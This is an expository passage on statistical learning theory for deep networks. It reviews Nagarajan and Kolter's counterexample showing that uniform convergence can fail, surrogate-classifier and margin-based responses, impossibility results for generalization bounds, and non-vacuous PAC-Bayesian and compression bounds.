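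*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) scored each measure by its worst case, because averages can hide failures. Each experiment changed one setting, such as the width or the size of the training set, and tested whether the measure and the generalization gap moved in the same direction. Some measures did well on average, but every measure had some change for which it always predicted the wrong direction, so none did better than a coin toss in the worst case.

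Entrants in a contest at the NeurIPS conference that year had to predict generalisation from the trained network and its training data. The winners, Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, measured how well the hidden layers separate the classes and how the network performs on blends of training images, but their scores are not upper bounds on the generalisation error.

A negative correlation does not refute a theorem, because every network in these studies has test error below its bound. A measure that correlates well may order thousands of similar networks correctly without limiting the error of any one of them, and the ordering may break when someone changes a setting that the study held fixed.

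### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on different numbers of MNIST examples, using a batch size of 1. They trained each network until 99% of its training examples had a margin of at least 10, which makes training sets of different sizes comparable.

| Quantity | Growth with m |
|---|---|
| Test error | m^(−0.43) |
| Distance of the weights from initialisation | at least m^0.4 |
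| Product of the spectral norms | m |
| Bounds by Bartlett and colleagues and by Neyshabur and colleagues | at least m^0.68 |

Ten times as many examples thus cut the test error by a factor of 2.7 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The parameter-counting bound doesn't involve the trained weights, so it falls as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors.

Nagarajan and Kolter trained from the same initialisation on two independent samples, and the distance between the two resulting sets of weights grew with m, as did their distance from the initialisation. This suggests that the weights do not stay in a small region, determined by the initialisation and the distribution, whose centre a covering bound could use as its reference point. The effect depends on the training method, since the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

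The measurements also show that the NVAC of a norm-based bound is too optimistic under these training conditions. Copying the sample keeps the norms fixed, but training on more real data can make them grow, so gathering more data might never bring the bound below 1.

### A classifier that generalises without uniform convergence

The growth of the norms might only mean that norms are a poor description of what gradient descent finds. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore constructed an example in which no description helps. Each input has K signal coordinates x₁ and D noise coordinates x₂, with D much larger than m. For an example with label y, the signal is x₁ = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate and independent of the label. Training starts the linear classifier f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ at zero weights and takes one gradient step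 that raises y·f(x) on every training example. The result is

w₁ = 2m·u and w₂ = Σ yᵢ·x₂ᵢ, summed over the sample.

The signal adds 4m·|u|² = 4 to the margin of every example. The noise adds about 32 on a training example, because w₂ contains that example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about 32. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32·√(m/D), which is about 1 for m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000.

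| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 32 ± 1 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Training, with x₂ replaced by −x₂ | 4 | −32 ± 1 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no errors on the training set S. With γ = 1, a new example has positive ramp loss only if its noise term is below −3, so the ramp risk is below 0.2%. But the classifier gets every example wrong on S′, the copy of S with the noise reversed.

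The reversed sample matters because it has the same distribution as an ordinary one. To get the strongest possible uniform convergence bound, Nagarajan and Kolter discard a set of unlucky samples with total probability at most δ. The class then contains only the classifiers f_S that training returns on the remaining samples S, and the bound only has to hold on those samples.

Let δ = 0.05. The samples S and S′ are each among those kept with probability at least 0.95. The classifier f_S has a ramp risk below 0.002 and misclassifies all of S′ with probability very close to 1. So all of these conditions hold together for some sample S. The class then contains f_S, and the bound has to hold on S′, where f_S has an average loss of 1 despite its risk being below 0.002. The bound must therefore be at least 0.998.

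For one fixed classifier, S′ would be a rare sample and easy to discard. But the same samples must be discarded for all classifiers, and every sample is the reversed version of another, so each one is bad for some classifier.

The norm bound for linear functions is uninformative here at any sample size. The weight vector has length 6√m, the inputs have length about √32 and the training margins are about 36, so 2Bb/(γ√m) is about 1.9 for every m. Giving each classifier its own error bar, as PAC-Bayesian and description-length bounds do, also doesn't help if the bars are two-sided. The bar for f_S must cover its gap on S′, so it is at least 0.998 wide for most samples.

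Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units on two classes that lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set size m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell like 1/√m. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, which again gives a sample with the original distribution. The network misclassified all of these points. This result is empirical, not proved. They conjecture that gradient descent finds decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training points.

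### How far the counterexample reaches

In this example, the loss is high on S′ and low on new data. A guarantee for a learner needs a bound only on the opposite gap, where the loss is low on the sample and high on new data, as the leaner argument for ERM showed. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result does not cover hypothetical bounds on that gap alone.

The argument still applies to the covering-number proof, however, because Rademacher complexity bounds the gap between empirical and true risk in both directions. At least 95% of samples are the reversed version of a sample that was kept, so for each of them the class contains a classifier that gets the whole sample wrong but has a risk near 0. The expected largest gap is therefore at least 0.94, and by symmetrisation the complexity is at least 0.47. The one-radius bound then implies that the metric entropy of the ramp losses at radius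 0.1 is more than m/4, so no m satisfies the last step of the proof.

In this example D has to stay much larger than m, so the distribution changes with the sample size. For fixed D, uniform convergence eventually holds. Linear classifiers on a million coordinates have a VC dimension of about a million, so uniform convergence at ε = 0.1 takes on the order of 100 million examples, while the classifier in the example already generalises after 1,000.

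This also explains why there is no conflict with the theorem that every learnable class in binary classification has uniform convergence. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out, that theorem is about learnability in general, and uniform convergence may still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, repeats another caveat from the 2019 paper, that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. Ledent and colleagues trained the networks in their experiments with explicit regularisation.

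### A surrogate for the trained classifier

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the trained classifier f̂ may belong to no fixed class with a small uniform gap. They propose applying uniform convergence to a surrogate f̃, a second classifier constructed alongside f̂, and splitting the risk:

R(f̂) = R̂(f̃) + [ R(f̃) − R̂(f̃) ] + [ R(f̂) − R(f̃) ].

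Uniform convergence over the class of surrogates bounds the middle term. The last term needs a separate argument about how much the surrogate differs from the original on new data. One construction replaces f̂ with its distribution given only part of the information about the training run. Another refits the classifier after changing the label noise in the training data.

In the linear example, the surrogate can keep w₁ and drop w₂. Since w₁ is 2m·u for every sample, the class of surrogates has a single member, and Hoeffding's inequality is enough. The surrogate's margin is 4 on every example, so its ramp loss is 0. The remaining term is the probability that the noise lowers a new example's margin below 1, which is less than 0.2%, so the guarantee is close to the best possible.

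Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated the idea of dropping w₂. They object that a small bound for the reduced classifier would not fully explain why the original generalises, and that no uniform bound can account for the difference between the two classifiers in their example. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. Uniform convergence is useful in the decomposition, but handling the last term requires knowing that the noise in new data is independent of w₂. This is known in a constructed example, but for a deep network trained on photographs, one would first have to find out which part of the weights is noise.

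### Margins relative to the largest possible margin

In 2022 Margalit Glasgow, Colin Wei, Mary Wootters and Tengyu Ma proved generalisation without uniform convergence over a class, both in the linear setting of Nagarajan and Kolter and for a two-layer network learning a quadratic function. They showed that if the signal is strong enough, any classifier whose margin falls only a small fraction short of the largest possible has almost no test error, while a classifier with half the largest margin may fail completely. Under slightly stronger assumptions, they also proved that one-sided uniform bounds and classical margin bounds fail for these near-maximum-margin classifiers, which closes much of the gap left by Nagarajan and Kolter's 2019 paper.

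The example shows why closeness to the largest margin matters. A classifier that uses only w₂ has training margins of 32 and a weight vector of length √(32m), but its predictions on new data are random guesses. Its normalised margin, the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, is 94% of the full classifier's. The norm bound is 2.0 for this useless classifier and 1.9 for the good one. Any bound that varies smoothly with the normalised margin also has difficulty separating the two, because it must be at least 0.5 for the useless one.

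### What no bound of a given kind can do

Peter Bartlett and Philip Long asked in 2020 whether a better formula could fix bounds that depend only on the learned function, the number of examples and the confidence δ. They studied linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the learner returns the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. For some distributions with noisy labels, this learner's excess risk goes to 0 as the sample grows. They proved that any valid bound that depends only on those three quantities, and satisfies a mild condition on how it varies with the sample size, must sometimes stay above a positive constant for such distributions.

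The learner ignores repeated examples. Let Q be the uniform distribution on N examples drawn from a favourable distribution. A sample of size N from Q contains about 63% of these examples, some more than once. The learner therefore returns the same function as it would for 0.63N fresh examples from the original distribution, where it does well. Under Q, however, another function fits all N examples perfectly, while the learner's function does not fit the noise in the 37% it has not seen. Its excess risk is therefore at least 0.37 times the variance of the noise. A valid bound must be at least this large under Q, and only the difference in sample size can make it smaller under the original distribution.

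*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger, 2023) proves a broader result. In the overparameterised setting, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned function, as margin bounds do, can be close to the true risk for all algorithms and all distributions.

A simple case shows why. Let k inputs be equally likely, with k much larger than m, and let the class contain every labelling of them. The correct labelling is chosen at random. One algorithm happens to return this labelling, so its error is 0. Another matches the training labels and guesses the rest, so its error is about 1/2. The training set and the returned function have the same joint distribution for both algorithms. A valid bound computed from the training set and the returned function must be about 1/2 for the algorithm that guesses, so it is usually about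 1/2 for the algorithm with error 0 as well.

Avoiding this problem requires using facts about the algorithm or the distribution. Gastpar and colleagues show that bounds that also depend on the algorithm face a trade-off, because if an algorithm can learn enough different distributions, no such bound can be tight for all of them. Jiao and colleagues' 2026 review describes complete error analyses that follow projected gradient descent on networks of many parallel subnetworks and compare its output with a network constructed for the comparison. The review's standard decomposition still uses a two-sided uniform gap.

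According to *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, later attempts at one-sided bounds have had little practical success, and no result yet explains why networks trained in the usual way generalise. By contrast, Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that existing theory already explains much of this generalisation. Wilson relies on PAC-Bayesian bounds and on a version of the finite-class bound that replaces ln|F| with ln(1/P(f)), where P(f) is the weight assigned to the function f before seeing the data. Such a bound can be small for a huge network if training finds a function with a short description.

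### Bounds below 1 by other methods

PAC-Bayesian bounds limit the average error of a randomly perturbed network. They grow as the distribution over networks moves away from one fixed before the data arrive. In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used them to prove error rates of at most 0.16 to 0.22 for networks on a two-class version of MNIST. Wenda Zhou and colleagues later obtained bounds below 1 by compressing trained networks. Locus Lab (2019), the blog of Kolter's research group, objects that such guarantees apply to a stochastic or compressed network, while the bounds for the original remain large. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to remove the need to alter the network, and reports that similar methods now give informative bounds for versions of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMA2. A simpler method is to hold back test data. With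 10,000 unseen images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most about 0.015 above the measured one. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani leave such two-step methods out of their comparison because they do not explain how training found a good network.
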